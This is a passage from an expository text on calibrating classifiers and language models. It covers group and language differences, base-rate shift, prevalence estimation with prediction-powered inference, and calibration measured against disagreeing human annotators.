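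Calibration is an average over the whole test set, so errors can cancel between groups of texts just as they do between tags. Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 articles from each of two newspapers and gives every article a 40% probability of being critical of the government. If 500 articles from the first newspaper and 300 from the second are critical, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the 2,000 together, and its estimate of 800 critical articles is correct. But anyone who uses it to compare the newspapers will conclude that they are equally critical, when the true rates are 50% and 30%.

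Calibration can differ between languages. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models trained mainly for English, such as LLaMA3, were calibrated only in English, while the multilingual Aya was overconfident in every language tested. Testing LLaMA3 only in English would have misled users of other languages about its calibration.

A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. If "medical questions" is on the list, then 80% of the answers to medical questions that score 0.8 have to be correct. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures multicalibration by the squared calibration error within each group. The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted groups, and within each group it holds only on average.

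Calibrating each group separately also doesn't make a model equally useful to all of them. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) let language models decline the questions they were least confident about, and measured the share they could answer in African languages without exceeding their English error rate. Correcting each language with Platt scaling lowered the calibration error but left this share unchanged. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the model still declines the same questions first.

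### New base rates and new kinds of text

A classifier can lose its calibration without changing at all. Suppose half the documents in the test set are positive, and the classifier gives 0.8 to 80% of the positive documents and 20% of the negative ones. It gives 0.2 to the rest. Both probabilities are calibrated. Now apply it to 1,000 new documents, of which only 100 are positive:

| Prediction | Positive documents | Negative documents | True label frequency |
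|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 720 | 0.03 |

The probabilities sum to 260 × 0.8 + 740 × 0.2 = 356, more than three times the true count. Counting the documents above 0.5 gives 260, which is also much too high. An older method, adjusted classify and count, corrects the second figure using the classifier's true and false positive rates, here 0.8 and 0.2. It gives (0.26 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.10, the true proportion of positive documents.

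Keith and O'Connor created a large shift of this kind by training on reviews that were only 10% positive, when the businesses averaged 82%. The summed probabilities were then too low by 46 points on average, and the 90% intervals contained the true share 0.1% of the time. Their own method removes the training base rate θ₀ from each prediction and looks for the new rate θ that maximises

$$\sum_i\log\Big(\theta\,\frac{q_i}{\theta_0}+(1-\theta)\,\frac{1-q_i}{1-\theta_0}\Big)$$

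For the documents in the table, this also gives θ = 0.10. On the Yelp data, it reduced the average error to 6.9 points, but its intervals still contained the true share only 44% of the time.

Both corrections assume that positive documents look the same in the old and new collections, and that negative documents do too. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, argue that this assumption is often wrong for labels assigned by annotators. They distinguish intrinsic labels, such as a text's author, which exist before the text, from extrinsic labels, which readers assign in response to it. Whether an article treats immigration as an economic issue is an extrinsic label. For these labels, it is more plausible to assume that the mix of texts changes but the same text would get the same label in any year.

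To estimate the proportions of extrinsic labels, Card and Smith recommend adding up the probabilities of a well-calibrated classifier. They trained logistic regressions with different regularisation strengths and chose the one with the lowest calibration error on held-out data, measured with Nguyen and O'Connor's equal-count bins. On news articles and helpfulness votes on Amazon reviews, this approach had the lowest average error in estimating later proportions. The adjusted method did worse on these data than simple counting. On two datasets with intrinsic labels, no method was clearly best, probably because the real changes in base rate were small.

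Even if readers' judgments never change, calibration can fail on a new mix of texts. The tagger described earlier gives an 80% probability of being a noun to two kinds of words. Words of the first kind are always nouns, and words of the second kind are nouns 60% of the time. In a collection that contains only the second kind, the tagger's 80% predictions are right 60% of the time. Card and Smith found that every method they tested, including their own, could still make large errors.

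### Labelling a sample from the new collection

When annotators can label documents from the new collection, Card and Smith advise labelling a random sample and reporting its proportions. With 400 documents and a true share of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points, regardless of how good any classifier is. In their simulation, random sampling did better than summing a classifier's probabilities for every amount of labelled data, even though the classifier had the correct mathematical form.

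More recent methods combine the sample with the model's predictions. Prediction-powered inference takes the average prediction over all N documents and adds the average error in a random sample of n:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}(y_i-q_i)$$

If a language model's probabilities for an event average 0.30 over N = 1,000,000 texts, and in a random sample of n texts they average 0.31 while the human labels average 0.26, the corrected estimate of the event's frequency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. This estimate is right on average even if the model is badly calibrated. When N is much larger than n, its standard error is at most about √(Brier score/n). The model makes the estimate more precise by separating true events from false ones, so a model that repeats the base rate is calibrated but adds no precision beyond that of the human labels alone.

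Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether using a model's probabilities gives better estimates than using only its chosen labels. They used three language models on three collections of political and social texts, and estimated differences such as how much more often opinion appears in partisan than in centrist media. Without correction from human labels, probabilities were better in only five of nine comparisons. With correction, they were better in all nine, reducing the error by 3% to 21%. But on hate speech, the corrected estimates from two of the three models were less accurate than estimates from the human labels alone. A version that also learned from the human labels how to use the probabilities was more accurate than the human-only estimates every time.

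*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) applies the method to 17.7 million tweets, using a human-labelled sample to correct a language model's labels. When it compares political camps, it treats the assignment of accounts to camps as error-free, so its intervals omit the uncertainty in those assignments, much as the *New York Times* intervals omit uncertainty from the parser.

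*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that better model outputs can't correct the bias from a wrong definition. If annotators follow instructions to label every strike as a protest, the estimated total will include strikes even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

### When annotators disagree

So far, y has been 1 or 0 because each item in the labelled data had one answer. For some texts there may be no single answer. The ChaosNLI dataset contains pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, who decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given that a woman "crafts a design on a loom", 35 people thought it followed that she was sewing, 34 thought it was ruled out, and 31 chose neither.

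Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue against treating the majority label as the truth when measuring calibration on such data. They imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities exactly equal the shares of people choosing each label. Its first choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. On their ChaosNLI pairs, its ECE was 0.25. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier, which got the majority label wrong for 26% of the pairs, had an ECE of 0.14. The standard score therefore ranked RoBERTa above a classifier that described the annotators perfectly.

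One proposal is to compare the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label, separately for each text. One measure adds up the absolute differences over the labels and halves the sum. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but this distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the number of texts with almost no error also fell. The approach needs many annotations per text, which few datasets have. The shares also depend on who the annotators are, and an average over two groups with different views may not describe either group.

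The majority label is still the right target when a majority decides the outcome. Suppose a panel of moderators votes on whether a post breaks the rules, and 70% of all moderators would say yes. The probability that a random moderator says yes is 0.70, but the probability that a majority does is 0.84 for a panel of five and almost 1 for a panel of 101. The ideal classifier above is underconfident about the panel's verdict because it gives the probability for a single moderator. A system that predicts the verdict should give the probability for the majority, and it can be tested against majority labels as long as the test panels are the same size as the real ones.

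A single label also makes sense when the annotation guidelines prescribe one reading. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) accept calibration to correctness in that case. Much part-of-speech tagging works this way, although they list tagging among the tasks where annotators can plausibly differ. They object more broadly to using one set of probabilities to represent both disagreement among people and the model's uncertainty. If a model gives three labels a third each, a user can't tell which of the two this reflects.

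Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compute the ECE with labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution, so that a confidence of 0.7 is right if 70% of annotators agree. In an artificial dataset where annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered the ordinary ECE from 3.3% to 1.1%. But it raised the ECE on drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%, because it made the model more certain about the cases that divided the annotators.

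Fitting the temperature to one randomly drawn annotation per example worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution. This suggests that datasets with one annotator per text can be used to fit the temperature, provided that the annotators are a fair sample of the people whose judgements matter. However, the ECE on drawn labels is still an average, so it can hide errors in opposite directions that a text-by-text comparison would reveal.

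When a question has a true answer, vote shares also need to be tested for calibration. If 60% of people choose an option, the probability that it is correct may be much higher or lower than 60%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) therefore applies the usual definition of calibration to vote shares.
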